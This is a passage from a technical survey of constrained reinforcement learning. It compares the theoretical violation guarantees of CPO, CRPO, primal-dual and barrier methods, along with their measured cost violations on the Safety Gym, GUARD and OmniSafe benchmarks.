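$$\text{soft} = \Bigl[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl(J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr)\Bigr]_+ , \qquad \text{hard} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[J_C(\pi_k) - d\bigr]_+ .$$

Hard violation is never smaller than soft violation, so a bound on the hard total also limits the soft total. The reverse is not true. In the table, the soft total is zero after every cycle, while the hard total keeps growing.

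Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one run and drives too cautiously in the next, which doesn't undo the crash. They add that the policies actually oscillate, so the cancellation is not just a weakness of the proofs. Soft violation is still the right measure for some constraints, such as an advertising budget where underspending on Tuesday may make up for overspending on Monday.

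Guarantees also differ in the policies they cover:

- Every iterate. This matters most when the agent trains in the real world.
- The average of the iterates, which an engineer can deploy by picking a stored policy at random before each run. For finite problems, Ding and colleagues use a neater fact in their proof. Averaging how often the policies visit each pair of state and action gives the frequencies of one single policy, which has exactly the average reward and cost. In the example that policy is $p = 0.25$. Averaging the weights of neural networks has no such effect in general.
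- The last iterate, which is the policy that engineers normally deploy.
- A policy from a filtered list, as in CRPO. Violations cannot cancel, because each listed policy has passed the cost test. The reward guarantee is only an average over the list, so an unlucky draw can still perform badly.

Many theorems assume that the algorithm knows the exact reward and cost of each policy. Others allow estimates but require a simulator that can start from any state and action. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) lists both CRPO and the standard primal-dual method among the methods that need such a simulator. A team that has one can let the agent break the limit in simulation without hurting anyone, so safety at every iterate matters most to teams without one.

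The guarantees also depend on the type of policy. Tabular policies have a separate number for each state-action pair. With neural networks, the bounds usually contain an extra error term that more training doesn't remove.

### CRPO's claimed advantage

Xu and colleagues claim that CRPO reduces violations faster than the primal-dual method when a neural network represents the policy. After $T$ updates, their bound on the violation is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, while the bound they cite for the primal-dual method is of order $1/T^{1/4}$. Ignoring constants, a tenfold reduction in violation takes 100 times as many updates at CRPO's rate and 10,000 times as many at the primal-dual rate.

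The slower rate of $1/T^{1/4}$ comes from *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a 2020 paper by Ding, Zhang and colleagues, and applies only to a general class of smooth policies. For tabular policies, the same paper proves a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ for both reward and violation, so CRPO's rate was no faster in that case.

The $1/T^{1/4}$ rate also turned out to reflect the proof more than the algorithm. The earlier formula for a learned multiplier shows how such a rate can arise. The average violation is the rise in the multiplier divided by $\eta T$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, the violation is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ if the multiplier stays bounded. If a proof can only show that the multiplier stays below something like $T^{1/4}$, the same formula gives a bound of order $1/T^{1/4}$ on the violation.

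In their 2022 analysis, Ding and colleagues keep the multiplier below a ceiling and use the shadow price to bound the violation. They first show that the average of the iterates satisfies

$$\text{reward shortfall} + C \times \text{violation} \le \delta,$$

where $C$ is the ceiling and $\delta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. A policy that exceeds the limit by $v$ can earn at most $\lambda^* v$ more than the best feasible policy, so its shortfall is at least $-\lambda^* v$. Putting this into the inequality gives

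$$(C - \lambda^*)\,v \le \delta.$$

If $C$ is at least $2\lambda^*$, then the violation $v$ is at most $2\delta/C$. In the example, with $C = 5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the violation is at most 0.04.

The result is a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ for smooth policies too, up to an error that reflects what the policy class cannot represent. CRPO's bound contains the same kind of error. The theorems cover different policy classes, since Xu and colleagues analyze one particular two-layer network, but the difference in rates that they pointed to no longer exists.

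Another primal-dual method has an even faster rate. *Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that the method's reward shortfall and violation both shrink like $\log(T)/T$. After a million updates, $\log(T)/T$ is about 0.000014, compared with 0.001 for $1/\sqrt{T}$.

CRPO also has no advantage in its constants. Its tabular bound grows with the square root of the number of state-action pairs, while the primal-dual bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. For the earlier problem with 100 states and 4 actions, CRPO's theorem requires nearly 80 billion updates. The primal-dual theorem requires about 5 billion to bring both errors down to 1, assuming exact values and a cautious policy with a slack of at least 1.

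### Zero violation from a tighter limit

An engineer can eliminate a small violation by training with a stricter limit than the real one. If the average cost ends at most 0.1 above the training limit, training with a limit of 0.9 keeps it at or below 1.

Ding and colleagues prove that this works for their primal-dual method, with a margin proportional to the target accuracy. The lost reward is proportional to the margin, and for small margins the ratio between them is the shadow price. In the example, a margin of 0.1 lowers the best reward from 2.5 to 2.25. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same idea in a method that Ni and Kamgarpour list as needing no simulator.

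However, the violation is zero only on average. With the ordinary multiplier and a limit of 0.9, the agent in the example would still take the risk in about 22.5 percent of rounds, at a cost of 4 each time.

Tightening works with CRPO as well as with primal-dual methods, since a user can subtract the tolerance from the limit. In either case, some policy must stay strictly below the original limit to leave room for the margin. This is impossible if costs are never negative and the limit is zero.

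### Guarantees for the last policy

A guarantee for the last iterate is harder to prove, because the oscillation has to die out. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* gave the first explicit rates for methods that update the policy and the multiplier at the same pace. One of its two methods adds an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy, and a quadratic term in the multiplier. A setting $\tau$ controls the size of both. The multiplier update becomes

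$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; (1 - \eta\tau)\,\lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

with a ceiling on $\lambda$ as before. The multiplier now loses a small fraction of its value at every update, which helps damp the oscillation.

The entropy bonus changes what a price can do. In the original example, no multiplier singles out $p = 0.25$. With the bonus, each multiplier has exactly one best policy, given by

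$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \exp\left(\frac{10 - 4\lambda}{\tau}\right).$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, a multiplier of about 2.527 makes $p = 0.25$ the only best choice.

With the quadratic term, the multiplier stops changing only when the cost exceeds the limit by $\tau\lambda$, so the method settles at a cost of about 1.25 with $\tau = 0.1$ and about 1.025 with $\tau = 0.01$. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this violation but makes the policy more sensitive to the multiplier. At $\tau = 0.01$, a multiplier that is too low by 0.01 moves $p$ from 0.25 to 0.95. This tradeoff helps explain why guarantees for the last iterate need more updates than guarantees for the average. A tighter limit can remove the remaining violation, and with this method the result applies to the final policy itself.

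The paper's second method uses optimistic gradients and needs no $\tau$. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per update, but that factor depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Müller and colleagues extended the regularized method to several constraints and to an agent that must learn how its environment works. They proved that its total hard violation grows more slowly than the number of rounds, which nobody had shown for an efficient primal-dual method. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) had proved this for a related method that updates only the multiplier by gradient steps, but that method required too much computation to scale. Müller and colleagues assume strict feasibility, finitely many states and actions, and runs of a fixed length.

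Total violation can grow slowly and still include accidents. If the total hard violation after $K$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{K}$, then it is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds. Up to 1,000 rounds could then exceed the limit by 0.1 each, or a single round could exceed it by 100 if costs can be that high.

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption, required in many earlier proofs, that a run can start in any state. That assumption is false for a robot that always starts in the same position. The new proof also allows several constraints and extends to log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of features.

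For an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, their primal-dual method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ updates, compared with $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for the regularized method from 2023. CRPO's theorem gives a bound on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for a policy from its filtered list. At an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is about 3,200 updates for the primal-dual method, a million for the regularized method and 100 for CRPO.

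Lu and colleagues can close most of this difference by updating the policy several times per multiplier update. With $n$ policy updates, the exponent falls from 3.5 to $2 + 3/2^n$, so three updates bring it below 2.4. The entropy bonus lets the algorithm compute the policy to deploy from the final multiplier. A learned multiplier can therefore determine a randomized policy if the objective also rewards randomness.

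### When the costs themselves are uncertain

Estimation error can matter more than any of these rates. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) studies a setting modeled on training a language model, in which the reward is helpfulness and the constraint is a minimum level of harmlessness. People compare pairs of runs on both qualities, and the algorithm uses their votes to estimate the advantages of actions. It updates the multiplier using people's judgments of whether single runs are harmful.

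For tabular policies and under strict feasibility, the average violation is at most of order

$$L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of people who answer each question, $H$ is the length of a run, and $L$ measures how strongly errors in the votes affect the estimated values. With 256 people and $L = 1$, the first term is about 0.15, and $1/\sqrt{T}$ falls to the same value after $T = 46$ updates. To keep the overall rate at $1/\sqrt{T}$, $M$ has to grow like $T\log T$. Ignoring constants, 10,000 updates would require about 92,000 people per question.

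The bound may be loose, because in a simulated problem with 10 states and 4 actions, the violation fell at a similar pace with 16, 64 and 256 evaluators. A second version of the algorithm compares the current policy with a slightly altered one instead of asking about every state and action, but its rate is slower, at $1/T^{1/4}$.

Exploration causes additional violations. Zhou and colleagues study environments whose structure the agent must learn from data, and distinguish the policy that the algorithm reports in each round from the one it runs to gather that data. Over $K$ rounds, their best bound on total hard violation grows like $\sqrt{K}$ for the reported policies and $K^{7/8}$ for the policies the agent runs, with exploration tuned separately for each bound. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the bounds are 100 and about 3,200. A bound on the reported policies can therefore leave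 out most of the violation that occurs during training.

### Safety throughout training

An agent that knows nothing about costs may break the limit with its first policy, whatever algorithm it uses. This is consistent with the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, in which every method that achieves zero hard violation starts from a known set of safe actions.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that a log-barrier method can stay safe without a model of the environment or a simulator. The method takes gradient steps on an objective like IPO's. Training has to start strictly inside the limit and take steps small enough that none crosses it. With high probability, every policy in the run is then feasible, and the last one is close to the best possible.

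Earlier theory for this kind of method showed only that it reaches a policy where the gradient is nearly zero, and such a policy need not be good. Ni and Kamgarpour get the stronger result by assuming that the policy's parameters have enough influence on its behavior and that the policy class can represent good policies reasonably well. The result still includes an error that depends on how well the class can represent them.

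Staying safe during training requires more data. The log-barrier method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples, while the primal-dual method with zero average violation needs $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as much data with the log-barrier method and 16 times as much with the primal-dual method. At an accuracy of 0.1, the log-barrier method needs roughly 100 times as many samples as the primal-dual method.

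The example suggests that this is because a barrier policy close to the best one has little slack, which the algorithm has to measure reliably before each step. At $p = 0.245$, the slack is 0.02 and the cost of a single run has a standard deviation of 1.72, so one update takes about 67,000 runs to bring the standard error down to a third of the slack. With a slack of 0.002, it takes 100 times as many.

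Ni and Kamgarpour point out that CPO's original safety guarantee relies on exact gradients. An agent that has to estimate its costs therefore cannot be sure that a step near the limit is safe.

### What still separates the families

The table lists the main theoretical results for each family. "Strict feasibility" means that the proof requires a policy strictly below the limit to exist, and "feasible start" means that training must begin with a policy that meets the limit.

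| Method | Policies covered | Can violations cancel? | Costs and policies | Strict feasibility | Feasible start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO and PCPO | Every iterate, up to a loose excess | No | Exact values, general policies | No | Yes, for the basic bound |
| C-TRPO | Every iterate, with convergence to the best policy | No | Exact values, infinitely small steps, flexible policies | Yes | Yes |
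| P3O | The best policy for the penalized objective | No | Exact values | Only to bound the penalty weight in advance | No |
| CRPO | A policy from the filtered list | No for cost, yes for reward | Estimated values, tabular or two-layer network | No | No |
| Ordinary primal-dual | Average of the iterates | Yes | Exact or estimated values, tabular or smooth policies | Yes | No |
| Primal-dual with a tighter limit | Average of the iterates, with zero violation | Yes | Exact or estimated values, tabular or smooth policies | Yes | No |
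| Regularized primal-dual | Last iterate | No | Mostly exact values, tabular or log-linear policies | Yes, in the 2023 and 2024 proofs | No |
| Log-barrier policy gradient | Every iterate, with a near-best last one | No | Estimated values, restricted policy classes | Yes | Yes |

The first three rows list no rate of convergence to the best policy. Ding and colleagues note that CPO and several related methods still lack such theory.

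CRPO's theorem still has an advantage over the primal-dual one because it does not require strict feasibility. The primal-dual bound on violation contains the term $2/\xi$, where $\xi$ is the slack of the most cautious policy. When $\xi$ is small, halving it roughly doubles the bound, so the same accuracy takes four times as many updates. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, $\xi$ is zero and only CRPO's theorem still applies, although its tolerance then permits a small amount of the forbidden harm.

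Regularized primal-dual methods, however, have a guarantee for the final policy, while CRPO's theorem covers only a policy drawn from the list. In the seven-update CRPO cycle from the previous section, a policy taken from an arbitrary update would exceed the limit five times out of seven.

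## Measured violation rates

The theoretical guarantees are loose or impractical, so only experiments can show how well these methods keep a robot within its limit. The paper introducing each method mostly reported good results for it, but CPO and PCPO did less well in tests on shared tasks.

### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a common set of constrained tasks. It has three robots: a simple one that turns and drives, a wheeled car, and a four-legged "Doggo". Each robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, at two levels of clutter, which gives 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorize a safe route.

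A step counts as unsafe if the robot enters a hazard or touches something forbidden. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and the limit in the experiments was 25 unsafe steps per episode, or 2.5 percent.

Besides the final reward and cost, Ray and colleagues measured the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. They prefer it to a sum of violations because it counts every unsafe event, including those within the limit. They admit that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. In the running example, the cycle of costs 4, 0, 0, 0 and a constant cost of 1 have the same rate.

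The table gives averages over the 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. Excess cost is how far the final cost is above the limit.

| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO with a learned multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a learned multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

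CPO removed about 40 percent of the excess cost, while the two Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of it. Over all of training, CPO's cost rate was more than twice theirs. CPO also earned far more reward, but Ray and colleagues rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below any agent that meets it.

However, an agent can meet a limit without learning the task. With Doggo, the Lagrangian methods earned at most 5 percent of the unconstrained reward, because the robot never learned to walk safely. CPO earned 55 percent, but its excess cost was slightly higher than unconstrained PPO's.

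Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and note that their result contradicts the original CPO paper. Joshua Achiam was the first author of that paper and an equal first author of this one, so the finding went against his own method, the best-known one that stores no multiplier. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) says that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and inspired the team "to press in a different direction". They turned to PID control of a stored, learned multiplier, which he describes as a small change that made training much more stable and robust.

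### Why a fresh price can be too low

CPO's price formula suggests one possible source of the error. When the policy is exactly at its limit, the price is the inner product of the reward and cost gradients divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. In the example, that is $40/16 = 2.5$.

Now suppose the policy is a network with many parameters, and noise adds random components to the estimated cost gradient. These components are unrelated to reward or cost, so on average the overlap stays at 40, but they make the gradient longer. If they add 4 to its squared length, the price falls to $40/20 = 2$. The update then raises the true cost, and the policy drifts over the limit until the violation term in the formula makes up the difference. The policy stays over the limit as long as the noise persists.

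A learned multiplier corrects this kind of error because it keeps rising while the measured cost is above the limit, even if the gradients are wrong. CPO has no integral term to do this. This argument assumes that the errors in the two gradients are unrelated, and the benchmarks don't test it directly. PCPO divides by the same kind of quantity, so it should have the same problem.

### GUARD and a limit of zero

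*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports results on 45 tasks with nine robots, including robot arms and a drone. The robots move to goals, push a ball, chase targets or defend an area while avoiding fixed hazards or "ghosts" that pursue them. Every method uses TRPO for its policy updates, so differences in the results come from how each method handles safety. The cost limit is zero, and each result is an average over two random seeds.

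None of the constrained policy-update methods reliably reached zero cost. TRPO with a learned multiplier finished with a lower cost than CPO on 39 of the 45 tasks, and the counts against PCPO and IPO were also 39. However, CPO earned more reward than TRPO with a learned multiplier on 43 tasks. CPO finished with a higher cost than unconstrained TRPO on ten tasks.

The goal task with fixed hazards and the four-legged ant shows the pattern:

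| Method | Reward | Final cost (limit 0) |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 59.4 | 8.0 |
| CPO | 60.2 | 8.1 |
| PCPO | 60.4 | 8.9 |
| IPO | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| TRPO with a learned multiplier | 35.0 | 2.8 |

When the cost limit is zero, the ordinary update can raise a learned multiplier but never lower it, because costs are never negative. This growing penalty helps explain both the low cost and the low reward.

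CPO is supposed to consider reward only when it predicts that a single step can remove all the cost. Otherwise, it takes a recovery step, which ignores reward. CPO matched TRPO's reward, which it could hardly have done with recovery steps alone. If the code follows the published algorithm, CPO must therefore often have predicted that one step could remove all the cost, and the remaining cost shows that this prediction was wrong.

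The test provides little evidence about IPO. IPO's logarithm is undefined for every policy when the limit is zero, so the code must handle violations in a way the formula does not specify. Zhao and colleagues also set IPO's $t$ to 0.01, and at that value Liu and colleagues' bound permits a loss of 100 units of reward.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that Lagrangian-based methods are the safest group, but they include IPO in that group. The counts above support the same conclusion using only the ordinary learned multiplier. A variant that uses a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state generally earned more reward than the single multiplier, but its constraint cost was somewhat higher.

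Final costs can leave out much of the harm done during training. In a task where a three-jointed arm defended an area, the method with a learned multiplier finished with a cost of 0.8 per episode. Its average cost over all of training was 0.0056 per step, or 5.6 per 1,000-step episode, which is seven times the final figure.

### Running and navigation in OmniSafe

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists results after 10 million training steps on 14 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In six of the tasks, a simulated body runs under a speed limit, and in the other eight, a point robot or a car navigates around hazards. The cost limit is 25 in every task.

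| Method | Running tasks within the limit (of 6) | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 8) | Average cost in navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 | 0 | 40.1 |
| PCPO | 6 | 1 | 42.8 |
| P3O | 4 | 0 | 50.3 |
| PPO with a learned multiplier | 5 | 3 | 32.6 |
| TRPO with a learned multiplier | 5 | 2 | 28.7 |
| PPO with PID control | 6 | 2 | 30.2 |
| TRPO with PID control | 6 | 4 | 24.0 |

CPO met the limit on every running task but exceeded it on every navigation task. The Lagrangian methods also exceeded the limit on at least half of the navigation tasks, but by less than CPO. P3O exceeded the limit by the most in navigation, yet earned almost no reward there.

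The difference between the two kinds of task fits the argument about noise. The cost in running depends directly on the robot's speed, while the cost in navigation depends on occasional encounters in a layout that keeps changing, so a batch of navigation data gives a less reliable estimate of the cost gradient.

### The 2026 comparison

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO, their own primal-dual method, with eleven others on nine running and navigation tasks. They used the OmniSafe library, a cost limit of 25, five seeds and 10 million steps. The table shows some of their results beside OmniSafe's. Each entry gives the reward, with the cost in parentheses.

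| Method | Results from | Ant | Humanoid | Hopper | PointGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | OmniSafe | 3,099 (14.1) | 6,465 (0.2) | 1,714 (13.4) | 20.5 (28.8) |
| CPO | Belouadah and colleagues | 3,056 (19.6) | 6,213 (18.3) | 1,639 (28.1) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| PCPO | OmniSafe | 2,257 (10.4) | 5,852 (0.2) | 1,551 (15.5) | 18.6 (23.0) |
| PCPO | Belouadah and colleagues | 1,729 (18.5) | 4,706 (14.7) | 1,113 (22.5) | 19.8 (27.1) |
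| P3O | OmniSafe | 2,637 (20.7) | 6,342 (126.4) | 1,232 (16.3) | 1.6 (31.1) |
| IPO | Belouadah and colleagues | 3,124 (26.6) | 6,270 (30.4) | 186 (27.1) | 23.4 (27.5) |
| C-TRPO | Belouadah and colleagues | 3,043 (18.0) | 5,451 (15.9) | 1,597 (23.2) | 19.3 (24.8) |
| PPO, learned multiplier | OmniSafe | 3,262 (12.1) | 6,624 (5.9) | 962 (14.0) | 13.0 (25.8) |
| PPO, learned multiplier | Belouadah and colleagues | 3,134 (24.3) | 6,415 (25.5) | 607 (22.6) | 21.8 (22.0) |
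| PPO, PID control | OmniSafe | 3,213 (14.3) | 6,579 (3.8) | 1,713 (9.0) | 8.4 (25.7) |
| PPO, PID control | Belouadah and colleagues | 3,190 (25.3) | 6,417 (26.4) | 1,579 (21.4) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| CSPO | Belouadah and colleagues | 3,232 (24.5) | 6,497 (18.0) | 1,692 (7.1) | 23.8 (23.7) |

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks and had a high reward on most of them. The clearest exception was HalfCheetah, where its reward was 2,008, compared with 2,749 for C-TRPO at almost the same cost.

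The primal methods again did worse on navigation. C-TRPO exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks, and IPO exceeded it on all four. CPO exceeded it on three and finished at exactly 25.0 on the fourth. CPO's costs ranged from 25.0 to 33.3, closer to the limit than the 28.8 to 43.3 that OmniSafe lists for the easier versions of the same tasks.

IPO finished over the limit on eight of the nine tasks, although its barrier is meant to keep the policy some distance below the limit. Another penalty method, EPO, stayed within the limit on eight tasks, generally with less reward than CSPO. EPO uses a separate neural network to learn its penalty, so it still learns how heavily to weigh violations against reward.

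### Recovery after a violation

A final cost does not show how an agent behaves after it breaks the limit. Belouadah and colleagues therefore define three further measures, using training epochs of 20,000 steps:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs in which the average cost is over the limit, ignoring the first 30 percent of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit.
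- Reward preservation is the reward after the recovery divided by the reward before it.

The table of recovery results gives the number of violations instead of their frequency. Each violation counted must be an epoch over the limit, since some of the counts are too large to be separate violations.

| Task | Method | Time to safety | Epochs over the limit | Reward preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
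| Ant | CSPO | 5.2 | 123 | 1.00 |
| Ant | Learned multiplier | 14.0 | 122 | 1.00 |
| Ant | PID control | 8.9 | 135 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid | CSPO | 4.9 | 101 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid | Learned multiplier | 9.7 | 140 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid | PID control | 6.5 | 124 | 1.00 |
| CarButton | CSPO | 4.5 | 116 | 1.01 |
| CarButton | Learned multiplier | 11.8 | 214 | 0.85 |
| CarButton | PID control | 12.3 | 108 | 0.83 |

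A method can recover faster and still spend as much time over the limit. On Ant, CSPO and the ordinary multiplier spent the same number of epochs over it. Dividing that number by each method's time to safety suggests about 24 short violations with CSPO and about 9 longer ones with the ordinary multiplier. CSPO had the fewest epochs over the limit on five of the nine tasks.

Reward preservation was close to 1 in most cases, so policies usually lost little reward while recovering. Hopper was an exception, where the policy trained with the ordinary multiplier kept 82 percent of its reward and the one trained with CSPO kept all of it.

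The ratio means little when rewards are near zero or negative. On CarButton, PID control finished with an average reward of −1.36. If rewards are negative both before and after a violation, a ratio of 0.83 means that the reward improved.

CSPO recovered more slowly where the cost gradient was steep, as its design implies. On Humanoid, it took 6.2 epochs to recover in the steepest cases and 2.3 in the flattest.

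The recovery table covers only the six methods that store a multiplier, so it can't show whether CPO's recovery steps, which ignore reward, bring a policy back within its constraints faster than a rising multiplier does.

### Why papers disagree

The same algorithm can give very different results in the same software. On CarGoal, PPO with a learned multiplier had a reward of 13.3 and a cost of 21.7 in OmniSafe's results, but a reward of 27.7 and a cost of 26.8 in those of Belouadah and colleagues. On PointGoal, its reward was 13.0 in OmniSafe's results, 21.8 in Belouadah and colleagues' results, and 9.4 in Milosevic and colleagues' C3PO experiments. A new method could look much better or worse depending on which of these baselines it was compared with.

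CPO's rewards on PointGoal varied far less, at 20.5, 22.6 and 20.4 in the same three sources. This supports the claim that computing the multiplier afresh makes a method less sensitive to its settings, although CPO's cost exceeded the limit all three times.

Tuning is often uneven. Ray and colleagues tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warn that their results do not show each type's best performance. Belouadah and colleagues used different values of CSPO's $\alpha$ for running and navigation, but gave the ordinary multiplier the same step size and starting value on every task. Spoor and colleagues found that the best multiplier varies severalfold between tasks, so a single setting is unlikely to suit them all.

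Papers also measure cost at different times. OmniSafe evaluated the policies after training, whereas Belouadah and colleagues averaged over the last 100 epochs of training. This may explain part of the gap on Humanoid, where CPO's cost was 0.2 in one paper and 18.3 in the other.

The reported average is an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values. This reduces the influence of unusual results, but in safety those may be the ones that matter. For example, the interquartile mean of the costs 4, 0, 0 and 0 is zero.

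Experiments on CPO conflict partly because the original ones used cost shaping as a safety margin and Ray and colleagues did not. But CPO nearly met its limit in the original tests even without shaping, so the harder tasks that Ray and colleagues used probably explain more of the difference.

GUARD used two seeds, Safety Gym used three, and the two later comparisons used five. Even five can be too few when some runs fail badly. In OmniSafe's results, P3O's average cost on Humanoid was 126.4 with a standard deviation of 193.8, so a few bad runs may account for most of the average.

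Using the same cost limit for every task also makes some tasks much harder than others. In OmniSafe's results, TRPO without constraints had a cost of 46 on PointGoal and 933 on Ant. Meeting a limit of 25 means cutting that cost by 46 percent on PointGoal and 97 percent on Ant. A method's overall ranking therefore depends on which tasks the benchmark includes.

### Findings that recur

The best-supported finding is that CPO violates its constraints in navigation tasks, as seen in Safety Gym, OmniSafe, the 2026 comparison, and Milosevic and colleagues' experiments. An ordinary learned multiplier also tends to finish with a lower cost than CPO. It did so on average in Safety Gym and in OmniSafe's navigation tasks, on 39 of 45 tasks in GUARD, and on all four navigation tasks in the 2026 comparison. The 2026 comparison and Milosevic and colleagues' experiments use OmniSafe's code, but Safety Gym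 and GUARD have their own implementations.

It is less clear whether the lower cost requires giving up reward. The Lagrangian methods got much less reward than CPO in Safety Gym and GUARD. But in the 2026 comparison, the ordinary multiplier got more reward than CPO on two of the four navigation tasks, with a lower cost on both.

PCPO's reported advantage over CPO did not appear in GUARD's or OmniSafe's results. PCPO had the lower cost on only 20 of GUARD's 45 tasks and three of OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks. It also earned less reward than CPO on all six of OmniSafe's running tasks. P3O did best in the paper that introduced it, but it performed worst on OmniSafe's navigation tasks.

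C-TRPO's results have been easier to reproduce. In the 2026 comparison, its rewards on Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Hopper and PointGoal were within about 5 percent of those its developers reported in the C3PO paper. Its costs were somewhat higher but still within the limit on all five tasks. Both teams also found that it exceeded the limit on CarButton, with costs of 34.0 and 34.8.

PPO with PID control earned little reward on PointGoal in both sets of results that used the OmniSafe library, but TRPO with PID control had the lowest average navigation cost of the methods compared above. The library's PPO settings may have caused the low reward.

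The evidence for CSPO's advantage comes from a single paper by its developers. The evidence for CRPO is also limited, because none of these four benchmarks includes it. Its violation measurements come from the original paper's experiments on Cartpole and Acrobot and from tests by the developers of its successor, PCRPO.

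## Whether the price is given up or hidden

The benchmarks measure how much harm each method causes, but not whether its training objective trades that harm against reward. A robot could stay within its limit on every task even if it was trained on an objective in which enough output makes up for an injury. Whether primal methods avoid such an objective depends on what counts as a price.

### Four meanings of "price"

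The word can refer to four things:

- The shadow price is a fact about the problem and its limit. In the running example it is 2.5, even if nobody computes it.
- The implied price is a number inside an update, such as the one CPO computes and then discards.
- The learned multiplier is a number that an algorithm stores and adjusts.
- The trading rate is the rate at which the agent would accept more harm in return for more reward. An agent has one if a large enough reward for a harmful action would make it cause more harm.

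Primal methods remove only the learned multiplier. The shadow price is a property of the constrained problem, so no algorithm can remove it. An implied price appears in the updates of CPO and the projection methods, in the formulas for barriers and hinge penalties, and in the ratio of CRPO's constraint steps to its reward steps.

People who object to pricing safety mostly object to setting a rate at which it can be traded for output. When they say that injuries are not for sale, they mean that no increase in output would persuade them to allow more injuries. One can test whether a training method produces an agent like that by raising the reward and checking whether the harm increases.

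### Multiplying the reward by ten

Suppose the risky action's reward rises from 10 to 100, while its cost stays at 4 and the limit at 1. The best feasible policy is still $p = 0.25$ because the limit allows no more. The shadow price, however, rises from 2.5 to 25. The table shows where each method converges.

| Method | $p$ at reward 10 | $p$ at reward 100 | Price at reward 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
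| Fixed penalty of 3 per unit of cost | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Hinge penalty with $\kappa = 3$ | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Logarithmic barrier with $t = 20$ | 0.245 | 0.2495 | 25 |
| CPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Learned multiplier, no cap (long-run average) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Learned multiplier capped at 5 (long-run average) | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |

With the fixed penalty, the agent goes from never taking the risk to always taking it. The hinge enforces the limit at the original reward, but at the new reward, the penalized reward keeps rising beyond the limit at a rate of $100 - 12 = 88$, so the agent ignores the limit. Enforcing it would require a $\kappa$ above 25. With the barrier, the policy can move slightly closer to the limit but never past it.

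An uncapped learned multiplier adapts, but the agent causes extra harm in the meantime. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.1 for each unit of excess cost, so going from 2.5 to 25 takes 225 units. During that rise, the agent takes the risk every time for 75 rounds. If the reward rose to 1,000, the adjustment would take 2,475 units. A larger reward therefore leads to more harm under a learned multiplier, but only temporarily. CPO computes the new price at its next update, and the policy doesn't change.

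The policies on CRPO's list still pass the cost test, but with plain gradient steps each reward step is now ten times as long. At a step size of 0.001, the average cost of the policies the agent runs rises from about 1.01 to about 1.2. Trust-region steps, which Xu and colleagues used in their experiments, avoid this because their length doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

The test is weaker in larger problems because multiplying every reward by ten may only change the units. P3O in practice would pass it even with a modest $\kappa$, because Zhang and colleagues rescale the reward estimates to a standard spread, which cancels the factor of ten. A better test raises the reward of harmful actions alone. If harmless choices already give the reward estimates a spread of 100, raising the risky action's reward from 10 to 100 increases its rescaled reward about ninefold, so the rescaling cancels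 very little of the increase.

The results depend on whether a method enforces a limit whatever the reward or uses a fixed weight, which gives the agent a rate at which to trade violations for reward. This distinction does not separate primal methods from Lagrangian ones, since the hinge penalty is primal and fails, while an uncapped learned multiplier passes in the long run.

Ray and colleagues argue against fixed weights on practical grounds, because a designer who knows how safe the agent should be cannot work out or check the right weight before training. They also expect a cost function for a rule such as not striking a human to carry over from one task to another. The limit can carry over with it, but the weight has to be worked out again because it depends on the new task's rewards.

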